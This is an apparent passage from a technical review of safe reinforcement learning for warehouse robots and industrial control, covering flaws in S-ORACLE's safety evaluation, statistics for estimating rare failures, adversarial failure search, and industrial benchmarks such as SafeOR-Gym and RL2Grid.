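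S-ORACLE also differs from DVAE in several ways at once. It has another kind of dynamics model, a reward with a variance penalty, and five agents that vote. A researcher who wants to know which of these helps has to change one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| DVAE and ORACLE, both without safety terms | The effect of the better dynamics model |
| ORACLE with and without the variance penalty | The effect of penalising uncertain rewards |
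| One agent and five voting agents | The effect of the vote |
| S-ORACLE and the existing controller | Whether replacing the controller improves safety |
| S-ORACLE with and without a braking filter | How much of the safety a simple rule could supply |

The last comparison matters most to an engineer, because if the filter alone prevents nearly every collision, the variance penalty may only be slowing the robots.

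### What the safety score measures

The score in these tests is the *normalised negative return*, which is based on the penalties an agent collects, rescaled to a common range. It measures how much reward the agent lost, which is only indirectly related to how often it crashed.

In Lava-Maze, negative return may closely track the number of deaths, because each death brings exactly one penalty. If nothing else in the maze reduces reward, an agent with twice the negative return has died twice as often.

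A warehouse usually has more than one kind of penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a collision and 0.1 for every tick. A taxi that takes 100 ticks and collides once gets a total penalty of 20, and so does a taxi that wanders for 200 ticks without a collision. The operator would much prefer the second taxi, but both get the same safety score.

Rescaling also hides how dangerous the agents are in absolute terms. Scores of 0.2 and 0.4 could mean two and four collisions in a thousand trips, or 200 and 400. If the worst agent in the comparison sets the top of the scale, an agent's score also depends on which other agents are included. Two agents with penalties of 100 and 200 would score 0.5 and 1, but adding a third with penalties of 2,000 would change their scores to 0.05 and 0.1.

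Another difficulty is that all the agents are trying to raise their total reward, which includes penalties. An agent that learns the task quickly will collect fewer penalties than a slow learner, even if it ignores risk. An agent that stays in a corner has no collisions and may score well, depending on how much reward it loses by idling.

Counting collisions per thousand deliveries would avoid most of these problems. Each taxi's speed is also worth recording, because a moving robot's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at four cells per tick involves 16 times the energy of a crash at one.

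### Why the advantage might shrink

One possible reason for the shrinking advantage is that longer trips dilute it. On the three grids, the average distance between two randomly chosen cells is about 7, 15 and 27 moves. Suppose each move costs 1 and a collision costs 10, and that PPO has two collisions per trip and S-ORACLE one:

| Grid | PPO's penalties | S-ORACLE's penalties | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
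| 11 by 11 | 27 | 17 | 37% |
| 22 by 22 | 35 | 25 | 29% |
| 41 by 41 | 47 | 37 | 21% |

S-ORACLE halves the number of collisions on every grid in this example, but its measured advantage still falls by almost half.

Traffic density could have a similar effect. With the same number of taxis, the smallest grid is about 14 times as crowded as the largest. On the largest grid, even an agent that does nothing to avoid collisions would have few of them.

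The third explanation counts more against the method. The longest direct trip is 20 moves on the smallest grid and 80 on the largest, but the dissertation's longest rollout is 40 steps, so the agent can't practise an 80-move trip from start to finish in one rollout. A taxi also takes up a smaller share of the picture on the largest grid, one cell in 1,681 instead of one in 121, so the dynamics model loses less accuracy on average by leaving the taxi out.

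A researcher could separate these explanations by counting collisions directly, keeping the number of taxis per cell constant, and repeating the runs with the simulator in place of the learned model. If the advantage returns when the agent trains with perfect predictions, errors in the learned model had removed it. The answer matters for industry because the dissertation's example of a large warehouse has 255 by 255 stacks, about 39 times as many cells as the largest grid in the safety tests.

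### How well S-ORACLE plays

S-ORACLE's performance scores were mostly close to its rivals'. In Lava-Maze it scored 94, while IMPALA, a DeepMind method that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, scored 100. In one-on-one Deep RTS it scored 0.63, the same as PPO. It scored 0.96 in Deep Line Wars and 0.83 in ELF's Mini-RTS, where PPO scored 0.88.

The Lava-Maze result weakens the case for S-ORACLE. IMPALA scored higher, and it probably would not have done so if its trained policy often stepped into lava. It apparently learned to avoid the lava even though it was not specifically designed to avoid risk. Any advantage S-ORACLE has over IMPALA must therefore lie mainly in the number of deaths during training, but the safety comparison did not include IMPALA.

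If the Mini-RTS scores of 0.83 and 0.88 are treated as shares of games won, each agent would have to play about 400 games before the difference reached twice its standard error. With 50 games each, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

S-ORACLE averaged 833 on the StarCraft II mini-games, but about 87 per cent of that comes from a single game. The mini-games are scored on very different scales. In one, the agent earns a point each time it walks a unit to a marker. In another, its score is the amount of minerals and gas it collects, which can run into thousands. Doubling S-ORACLE's score in every mini-game except the dominant one would raise the average to about 941, as would a 15 per cent improvement in the dominant game alone. The average would be more informative if each score were first divided by a human player's score in the same game.

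Neither the three battle games nor the mini-games include the kind of catastrophe a warehouse must avoid. Their results are useful mainly for checking that S-ORACLE's caution hasn't made it incompetent. They are fairly reassuring on this point, since S-ORACLE matched PPO in Deep RTS.

Comparing final scores may be unfair to S-ORACLE. Andersen and colleagues concluded in 2019 that model-free agents are harder to train but perform better when they can draw unlimited samples from the environment. Since a warehouse can't provide unlimited samples as a game can, a more relevant test would compare the agents' policies after the same amount of real experience, such as the number of trips a site makes in a week.

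Learning from fewer samples can also make training safer, even without a risk term. If two agents fail at the same rate per step but one learns in a tenth of the steps, that agent causes a tenth of the failures during training. The 2020 journal article claims both better sample efficiency and better safety than model-free methods, and some of the safety improvement may come from the sample efficiency. Reporting failures per step alongside total failures would show how much.

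### Opponents with no interest in safety

The group compared S-ORACLE's safety only with that of PPO and the group's own DVAE. Standard PPO is risk-neutral, so it does not optimise for safety. Constrained policy optimisation and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier both existed well before 2022, and either would have been a more demanding comparison.

In running-robot simulations by Coursey and colleagues, adding a fixed penalty and a technique against forgetting to PPO cut its average safety cost by about 95 per cent. The tasks are too different for that figure to apply to a warehouse, but the result shows that an agent can be far safer than plain PPO without a learned dynamics model or a vote. Until somebody tests S-ORACLE against such an agent, its lead over PPO is weak evidence for its more complicated design.

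Methods that block unsafe actions are also missing. A recent example that suits grid worlds particularly well is *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), which adds a shield to Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns from transitions generated by a model. According to Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, most existing shields replace an unsafe action with either a random safe action or one chosen by a fixed fallback controller, without considering how the replacement affects later rewards.

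Jin and colleagues use a safe simulation of the environment to predict what follows from the safe actions, and adjust the agent's value estimates for the current situation. For example, suppose a taxi is about to drive into an occupied cell and could safely turn left, turn right or wait. If the left turn leads straight to the port, the adjusted estimates favor it. A fixed fallback might always make the taxi wait, and a random choice might send it right, into a long detour.

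The shield gives hard safety guarantees in discrete environments, which neither S-DVAE nor S-ORACLE does. As with a braking filter, the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Deep Warehouse with discrete controls would be a natural place to compare the two approaches. If the shielded agent delivered as many bins as S-ORACLE with no collisions, an operator would have little reason to choose S-ORACLE, which only lowers the risk.

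### Unequal tuning

Andersen tuned S-ORACLE extensively but left the competing algorithms at the reference settings supplied by their developers or standard implementations. This favours S-ORACLE, because deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and training batch size. Reference settings also usually come from other tasks, such as Atari games or simulated robots, and may work poorly for a warehouse.

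Andersen and colleagues had already found in 2019 that carefully tuned policy gradient algorithms can come close to optimal behaviour in simulated environments. PPO is a policy gradient algorithm, so by their own finding, an untuned PPO is a poor measure of what PPO can do.

Tuning can raise a score even when the settings make no real difference. Suppose all settings are equally good, but luck typically moves a run's score by 0.05 in either direction. The best of 20 runs will look about 0.09 better than an average one, and the researcher will report it as the tuned result. A competing method that is run only once doesn't get this advantage. The usual protection is to choose the settings with one group of random seeds and report results from another.

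If the settings do make a difference, the improvement is real, but a fair experiment would tune the competing methods equally, perhaps with 20 attempts each. For a safety comparison, it would choose each method's settings by collisions as well as reward. Without tuning, PPO might do worse simply because it explores too much.

S-ORACLE had the advantage of tuning but still came second in Lava-Maze and Mini-RTS and tied in Deep RTS, so it is unlikely to be the stronger player in those games. Its lead in the safety tests is less certain because the tuning may have contributed to it.

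Tuning also causes failures. If each of 20 trial settings trains an agent that crashes 50 times, the search causes 1,000 crashes before the final run begins, and a failure count from that run excludes them. These crashes don't matter in a game, but an engineer with a real plant would have to tune the agent in a simulator or inside the learned model, and the best settings there may not be the best ones for the plant.

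### The same warehouse, different scores

The group's warehouse baselines are also inconsistent. On a 30-by-30 grid with 20 taxis, the 2019 paper gives scores of 198 for DQN and 293 for PPO. Under the same label, the 2020 conference paper gives 496 for DQN and 139 for PPO, reversing their order.

These differences are large enough that whether a new method "performs comparably to model-free algorithms" can depend on which paper's baselines and which algorithm it is compared with. An agent that scored 290 would match the better 2019 baseline. It would score 58 per cent as much as the 2020 DQN baseline and more than twice as much as the 2020 PPO baseline.

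The scores could differ because the simulator or its reward may have changed between the papers, the agents may have trained for longer, or the group may have used different implementations. Luck could also contribute, especially if all 20 taxis change their policies during training. Each taxi then has to adapt to neighbours whose behaviour keeps shifting, and small early differences can grow. The 2019 paper listed as an open question whether agents with changing policies can work well together.

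Whatever the cause, readers should not combine numbers from the two papers. A new method needs to run beside DQN and PPO in the same version of the simulator, with the same reward and number of training steps. Publishing the scores of the same simple hand-written controller in each paper would also help. The controller doesn't learn, so if its score changes between papers, the simulator or the scoring has changed.

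### Repeating the experiments

Another group could start from the public code for Deep Warehouse and Deep RTS, but it would have to record the exact version it used. It would also need to settle what the agents' settings mean, because the formulas for risk and curiosity conflict with their descriptions. The safety threshold has a similar problem. Andersen and colleagues say that a higher threshold makes the constraint more restrictive, but the threshold caps the model's prediction error, so raising it would allow more policies. A replication should try both readings.

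The method names can also be misleading. The 2020 journal article calls its safety-aware method DVAE, the conference paper calls its version the Safer Dreaming Variational Autoencoder, and the dissertation uses S-DVAE. An earlier method without the safety features is also called DVAE, so averaging "DVAE" scores from several papers could easily combine results from agents that work differently.

The group's later article on safe and sustainable reinforcement learning for strategy games (2024) provides results to compare with the dissertation's. Given what happened to the warehouse baselines, it would be unwise to assume that a score has stayed the same just because the environment has kept its name. Because both sets of results come from the same group, agreement between them would be weaker evidence than a replication by outsiders.

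Researchers can also study learned warehouse control in other simulators. *Topology-Aware and Highly Generalizable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Retrieval* (2025) extends RWARE, the robot warehouse that Papoudakis and colleagues used to compare nine methods. In the extended version, items stand several deep, so a vehicle may have to move one item to reach another. Deep Warehouse does not model this. The paper's layout is based on a logistics company's warehouse in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, with 60 items and four entry and exit points at the corners, although the researchers altered some of the data to protect the company's confidentiality.

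The study measures the total lateness of deliveries, which matters to operators and fell to nearly zero by the end of training. The agent combines a graph neural network with a transformer. The researchers compare it with two agents that each use only one of these networks and with two hand-written heuristics, so they can estimate what each network adds and whether learning beats a simple rule. S-ORACLE's safety tests need the same kind of comparison.

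An outside group could also run S-ORACLE in RWARE, which has published scores for nine other methods. The group would first have to check what the simulator does when two robots try to enter the same cell. If it cancels one of the moves, the group would need to log each attempt as a collision, because otherwise every agent would appear to have no collisions.

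## Estimating failures too rare to see in tests

An agent that completes 100 test trips without a collision may be safe or just lucky. Telling which becomes harder as agents improve, because most short tests of a good agent contain no failures.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails each episode independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in N episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 3 per cent and N = 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 100 episodes without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent, but not lower ones.

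For a test of any length, the upper bound is the value of p that makes (1 − p)ᴺ equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

This is the *rule of three*. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), differs noticeably from this only for short tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, gives the exact bound as 13.9 per cent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 per cent after 50, where the rule of three gives 15 and 6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent, the 3 becomes 4.6.

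Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million episodes thus takes about three million episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs in N episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/N, so the same claim would require about 4.7 million episodes. Researchers should fix the test's length beforehand, because anyone who keeps extending a test until the result looks good will sometimes succeed by luck. Alternatively, they can use a sequential test, which accounts for early stopping in its calculations. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that such tests can sometimes reach a decision in a fraction of the trials.

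A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in two million episodes has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million without a failure. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about one in 13 million.

The calculation also requires independent tests. A million episodes with the same random seed may be one episode repeated a million times. Twenty taxis on one grid are not 20 independent tests either, because a single traffic jam can affect them all. *Physical AI* warns of similar dependence between physical trials that share a setup, an operator or a continuous run.

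Choosing the best of several agents also weakens the result. If 20 agents all fail in 3 per cent of episodes, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will complete 100 episodes without a failure. A researcher who tests all 20 and reports only the best should use 6/N instead of 3/N.

Finally, the test has to detect failures when they occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, a collision detector that misses taxis swapping places will record none of those collisions, however long the test runs.

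### Eight years or three days

The next table converts the rule into testing time. It assumes a warehouse with a thousand trips a day and a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time, the speed Andersen and colleagues measured for Deep Warehouse on one processor core. The table leaves out the time the agent's neural network needs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trips needed | Real warehouse | Simulator |
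|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 100 | 2.4 hours | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3,000,000 | 8 years | 3 days |

A busier site with 50,000 trips a day would need 60 days to complete the test in the last row, and every failure during that time would be a real collision. In the simulator, a hundred cores could finish the same test in about 43 minutes, which is one of the strongest arguments for a fast testbed.

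More detailed simulators take longer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used 231 processor-days to run 8 million episodes of a simulated humanoid robot, or about 2.5 seconds per episode. At that speed, three million episodes would take 87 processor-days.

Three million trips without a failure in Deep Warehouse bound the agent's failure rate only in that simulator, with the same mix of orders and the same number of taxis. The failure rate in a real warehouse could be higher than this bound. If the simulator's brakes work better than real ones, running more episodes will make the estimate of the simulated failure rate more precise but won't correct for the difference in braking.

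### Learning from weaker agents

Most random tests put an agent in easy situations. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict where an agent would fail, and tested the agent there. A good agent rarely fails, so the predictor has few examples to learn from. Their typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, and its entire training took fewer than 300,000. They therefore trained the predictor on records of the agent's earlier, weaker versions, which fell more often.

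The method has four steps:

1. Keep the training log, which shows each episode's starting situation, how far training had progressed, any random noise added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Leave out the earliest episodes, in which it failed very often.
2. Train the predictor to estimate the probability of failure from the other entries.
3. Draw many starting situations at random and run the finished agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk.
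4. Repeat the third step until the agent fails.

Uesato and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, a simulated car drove around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the second, a humanoid with 21 joints had to stay standing. The table gives medians over five agents for each task.

| Cost of finding one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
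| Episodes, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid, which reduces the speedup to 27 times for driving and 61 times for the humanoid. The researchers also tried rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but it found no failures for one agent because that agent had learned to handle those situations.

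The predictor works only if weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. Suppose early versions of a warehouse agent collide because they brake too late, while the finished one brakes well but fails when a position report is delayed. The predictor will keep directing the search to short gaps between robots, and the search may never try a delayed report.

In the Agder procedure, agents practise inside a learned model. If that model lets robots drive through each other, the training log will record those trips as successes. An engineer should save some of the weaker agents and run them in the simulator to get correct labels for the predictor.

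### Newer ways of searching

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also learns from the training log, but it predicts the whole episode instead of judging only its starting situation. It uses a recurrent state-space model, the kind at the core of ORACLE, to predict what the agent will do and how the episode will end. It then runs the 50 most suspicious cases in the real simulator. On average, its best versions found 14.5 new failures in a parking task, compared with 11.2 for the best competing combination of predictor and search. The corresponding averages were 21.5 and 17.6 with a humanoid, and 12.2 and 6.8 in a driving task.

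Random testing found fewer than one new failure on average in the parking and driving tasks, but the driving comparison is doubtful because the random roads were probably easier than those in the training log. When Xu and colleagues reran roads from the log, the finished agent failed on 12.8 per cent of them. At that rate, 50 random roads should produce about six failures.

They also corrected a common counting error. Many searches start from known failures and may find them again. In one version of their driving search, runs found an average of 36.8 failures, 33 of which were exact repeats.

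Search can even be slower than random testing. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested agents that failed in 56 to 226 of every 100,000 random episodes. Four existing search methods needed more tests than random testing to find a first failure in two of the four tasks. Lin and colleagues point out that many search methods look for low rewards, which give little guidance when a well-trained agent earns nearly the same reward every time.

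In their own method, a person predicts which situations will be hardest, testing starts there, and later tests are spread evenly over the remaining possibilities. In a warehouse, the person might suggest fast robots close together, a blocked port or a crowded junction. The method needed an average of 63 tests to find a failure in Cart-Pole, compared with 492 for random testing. For a humanoid, it needed 525, compared with 1,261. But one of the existing methods was faster in a third task, so no single method is a safe choice. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the number of tests.

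Engineers can also train on the failures they find. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simulated four-legged robot that failed about 3.6 times per 10,000 runs. The researchers used predicted risk to choose terrain for further training and to decide when a specialised policy should take over from the original one. The failure rate fell to 1.5 per 10,000, though much of the drop came from adjusting when the specialised policy took over. After such training, engineers need new tests because the agent has already practised on the old failures.

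The agents in these 2026 studies fail far more often than once in a million episodes. The 2018 humanoid, which fell once in 110,000 episodes, is still the harder test of whether search works for very rare failures.

### From failures found to a failure rate

A search deliberately picks dangerous situations, so the share of its tests that fail greatly overstates the failure rate in normal use. *Importance sampling* corrects this by giving each failure a weight:

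weight = probability of the situation in normal use / probability of the situation in the test.

Suppose 1 per cent of warehouse trips start in heavy traffic, where the agent fails once in a thousand trips, and it never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A random test of 10,000 trips has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure. If half the test trips start in heavy traffic instead, about five will fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is one in 100,000.

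With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank them, while the predictor helped pick one more than three times as reliable. The last version was not the most reliable, so an engineer should not assume that more training makes an agent safer.

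Uneven weights can also make a test much less informative than its number of trials suggests. He and colleagues ran 50 trials with a physical robot arm and estimated a failure rate of 3.7 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for a similar system trained on randomly collected data. But the weights were so uneven that the 50 trials were worth only about 12 equally weighted ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

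A blind spot in the predictor is more dangerous. If the search almost never picks a situation in which the agent fails, the estimate will usually be too low, and a single failure there will make it very high. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reduces this problem by mixing tests from suspected danger areas with tests from normal use. If a tenth of the tests come from normal use, no test's weight can exceed 10, and the rule of three still applies to that tenth. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 test trips are drawn from normal use and none of those 1,000 fails, the rule puts the rate of failures the predictor has missed at no more than about 0.3 per cent.

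### Checks for a safety report

Anyone reporting on the safety of a learned controller should provide:

- separate counts of failures during training and after it
- a cost limit, stated before the test
- results from many training runs with different random seeds
- the result of the worst run, as well as the average
- tests under changed conditions.

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) treats safety during training and safety in use as separate requirements. The training log cannot replace a test of the finished agent. When *DreamTest* reran most of the parking situations from its log, 71 earlier failures became successes and 20 earlier successes became failures.

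The cost limit should be in a unit such as collisions per thousand trips, because nobody can calculate a bound from a normalised score like S-ORACLE's. The report should also count unfinished tasks. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the agent either misses its goal or exceeds the limit. One of its policies for a simulated car exceeded the limit in 3.7 per cent of episodes but failed in 13.7 per cent overall. The researchers trained the constrained policies with a cost limit of 25 but tested them with a limit of 100, so a policy that passed might still often exceed 25.

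More test episodes cannot make up for too few training runs, because a warehouse may end up with the worst agent. The rule of three also applies to training runs. If ten runs all produce safe agents, up to 26 per cent of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. If a hundred runs, the number Andersen used for S-DVAE, all produced safe agents, that bound would fall to 3 per cent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a large robot benchmark that used one training seed per method and gave no measure of uncertainty.

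GS and colleagues also used only one seed per method, but their tests show how much a change in conditions can raise the failure rate. They ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and condition. In a task where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, their most reliable policy failed in 2.9 per cent of episodes. Adding random noise to its actions barely changed that rate. When they also added noise to its observations, scaled to a tenth of each signal's range, it failed in 68 per cent of episodes.

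For a warehouse, the conditions should include late position reports, worn brakes, blocked ports and more robots on the grid. Each condition needs its own test, and the tests must be longer to support a joint claim about all of them. For 95 per cent confidence about nine conditions at once, 3/N becomes about 5.2/N. Showing a failure rate below one in a million under every condition would then take 5.2 million clean episodes for each, or about 47 million in total.

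## Moving from the game to real equipment

An agent that passes its tests in a game isn't necessarily ready to control a plant. An engineer can move from the game to the plant in stages, starting with benchmark problems taken from industry, then using a detailed simulator of the particular plant, and finally the plant itself, with the existing controller ready to take over. Mistakes become more serious at each stage, so it's better to find a method's weaknesses early.

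### Production and supply problems

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine test environments from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In one, the agent chooses batch sizes for a chemical plant where every task occupies a reactor or mixer for several periods. In another, the agent runs three compressors that supply gas and has to service each one before it is likely to fail, with no stored gas to make up for lost supply. Other environments involve power stations, batteries, a supply chain and the blending of liquids.

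Each environment is a constrained Markov decision process, with a cost signal separate from the reward. The agent incurs costs if it overfills a store, starts a task when no equipment is available, changes a generator's output too quickly or produces a blend that fails its quality limits.

The test cases contain no randomness, and they are small enough for Gurobi, a standard optimisation program, to find the best plan that obeys every constraint. Researchers can therefore measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, which they cannot do in a full strategy game.

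Ramanujam and colleagues tested five algorithms. Besides constrained policy optimisation (CPO), there were two that add a Lagrange multiplier to a standard method (TRPOLag and DDPGLag), one that adds a penalty to PPO (P3O), and OnCRPO, which raises the reward while the cost is within its limit and otherwise works on lowering the cost. TRPOLag and OnCRPO did best overall. These are TRPOLag's averages over ten test episodes, where a cost of zero means no violations:

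| Task | Best permitted reward | TRPOLag's reward | TRPOLag's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a power system | −268 | −352 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273 | 20 |
| Switching power stations on and off | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9 |
| Batteries on a power grid | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 |
| Blending liquids | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 |
| Batch production, first version | 364 | −12 | 71 |
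| Batch production, second version | 364 | −11 | 71 |

In the first four tasks, at least one algorithm came within 35 per cent of the best reward with little constraint violation, but none did in the other four. In the blending task, every algorithm earned almost no reward and still broke constraints. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that batch production is hard because it combines all-or-nothing choices of equipment with limits that link one period to the next. For example, a batch started now ties up a reactor and uses materials that a later batch needs.

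The known optimum also makes violations easy to detect, because the solver's plan is the best one that obeys the rules, and any agent that scores higher must have broken them. In the power-expansion task, DDPGLag scored −19, far above the best permitted score of −268, but with a cost of 689,140. P3O did the same on a smaller scale in the maintenance task, with a reward of −1,188 and a cost of 752.

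For the power stations, P3O was the only algorithm with no violations, but its plan cost 2.8 times as much as the optimum. Under the paper's rule, the winner in such a case is the algorithm with the highest reward among those with a safety cost below 25. That is TRPOLag, with a safety cost of 9. An operator who can't accept any violation would have to choose P3O and pay for its more expensive plan, or keep the solver.

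On several tasks, P3O also performed very differently in testing than in training. Bui, Das and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications*, had warned that P3O may need careful tuning and can oscillate if its penalties are badly adjusted.

The benchmark is more forgiving than a real plant in two ways. First, some environments correct a bad order before carrying it out, for example by cancelling a batch when no reactor is free. The agent is penalized, but the simulated plant keeps running undamaged. A real plant has this protection only if someone has built it in. Second, the cases are deterministic, so ten test episodes of a nearly deterministic policy provide little more information than one and reveal almost nothing about rare failures.

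A plant as predictable as these test cases wouldn't need a learning agent, since the solver already finds the best plan. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about power systems whose parameters are well known. The benchmark is most useful for ruling methods out, because an agent that can't schedule three tasks on three machines with fixed demand is unlikely to cope once demand varies.

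### A month on the power grid

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) developed *RL2Grid* with transmission operators, on top of simulation software from the French operator RTE. The agent has to keep a power grid from collapsing over a month-long episode, which runs in five-minute steps and requires about 8,000 decisions. *RL2Grid* also adds uncertainty, since lines go out of service for maintenance and, in some versions, a simulated opponent disconnects them without warning.

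The agent can change how much the generators produce, which is expensive, or change how lines, generators and consumers connect inside a substation, which costs almost nothing. The second option is hard because of the number of combinations. In a substation with two connection points (buses), L lines, G generators and D consumers, the number of possible rearrangements is

2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1.

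A substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 possible actions. One with 17 elements has around 65,000. Marchesini and colleagues therefore ranked the actions by how long the grid survived after them and created several difficulty levels. The easiest level keeps the 50 best actions, while the hardest on the 36-substation grid keeps all 66,978.

This gives 39 tasks. Plain PPO managed the smallest grid fairly well and the others hardly at all. The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived with 50 actions available:

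| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with line failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The two rules imitate human operators. Under the idle rule, the agent acts only when a line rises above 95 per cent of its capacity. The recovery rule also returns each substation to its original layout during the quiet periods. On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised DQN's survival from 7 to 86 per cent, so a short hand-written rule made more difference than the choice between DQN and PPO. The rules slowed the computation and every run stopped after 48 hours, so the agents with rules had less practice, but they still did better.

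Even the best result on the largest grid with line failures is only about eight days out of thirty. One reason may be that the agent discounts future rewards too heavily. Marchesini and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 per step and chose 0.9. At that setting, a reward three hours away counts for about 2 per cent of its full value, so at noon the agent has little reason to prepare for the evening peak.

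The benchmark also has 64 tasks with safety constraints. In one set, the agent incurs a cost whenever supply falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes cut off. In the other, it incurs a cost for each overloaded line and each line that the simulator disconnects to protect it from an overload. Marchesini and colleagues tried PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on the smallest grid. The agent failed to control the grid, often exceeded its limits, and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents did. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to optimise.

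A limit of zero may also cause trouble because the multiplier falls only when the measured cost is below the limit, so here it can rise but never fall. An agent that fails often at the start keeps the resulting penalty for the rest of its training, however well it behaves later. This can explain only part of the result, because just one of the two sets has a limit of zero. The paper's main text applies that limit to supply failures, but its appendix applies it to overloads and sets the limit for supply failures at 50, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

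Su and colleagues note that most limits in a power system must hold at every instant, whereas the multiplier method restricts a total over time.

Marchesini and colleagues also list RL2Grid's limitations. Its grids are small compared with real ones, which may have thousands of buses. Su and colleagues mention simulations of one North American system with more than 60,000. RL2Grid's demand data are realistic but synthetic. Its simulator disconnects a line after a prolonged overload, while real operators do everything they can to prevent the line from overheating.

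### What a strategy game still adds

The industrial benchmarks have constraints that a plant engineer would recognise, financial costs or energy use, and equipment that needs maintenance. A strategy game has none of these unless a designer adds them, but it does have opponents that look for weaknesses.

The opponent in RL2Grid cuts lines at random. If losing one particular line out of 186 would bring down the grid, an opponent that picks lines with equal probability would need 186 attempts on average to find it. Grid operators require that the system survive the loss of any single component, and Marchesini and colleagues recommend testing this exhaustively or with an adversary tailored to the agent. A strategy game already provides a tailored adversary, because an opponent that learns to win will repeat whatever attack worked.

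Games also run faster and are easier to adjust. In minutes, a researcher can widen a path through lava or slow down every unit, and then run 100,000 episodes in less than a day. RL2Grid's difficulty levels change the number of available actions but not the grid's physics. It makes sense to find programming errors and compare hazards in the game, then use the benchmarks to discard methods that can't handle industrial constraints.

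S-ORACLE would be a reasonable candidate for both benchmarks, SafeOR-Gym and RL2Grid, and all of these environments use closely related interfaces. SafeOR-Gym would test its planning more than its risk avoidance. SafeOR-Gym has no randomness, so an accurate dynamics model would predict the same reward every time and the variance penalty would be zero. RL2Grid would test the penalty better because it includes unexpected line failures.

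### A simulator of the particular plant

Neither benchmark represents the engineer's own plant, so the engineer needs a simulator fitted to measurements from that plant. Such a simulator is often called a *digital twin*.

The existing controller is a good first test of such a simulator because it can run both there and on the real equipment. The engineer uses it to replay last month's orders in the simulator and compares the outcome with the equipment's log. If the log shows nine emergency stops per thousand trips and the simulator produces two, the simulator is missing something. Even if the results match, the test covers only the situations the existing controller gets into, and the new agent will get into others.

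Small errors in the simulator matter more than they seem to, because a trained agent tends to work close to its limits. Su and colleagues warn that this can happen with several safe methods, including multipliers and safety layers, because the highest reward often lies right beside the constraint. Suppose robots must stay one metre apart, and following more closely means more deliveries. The agent may learn to keep a gap of 1.02 metres. If real robots need five centimetres more to stop than simulated ones, the gap shrinks to 0.97 metres, and the agent breaks the limit on almost every trip, even though it never did so in the simulator.

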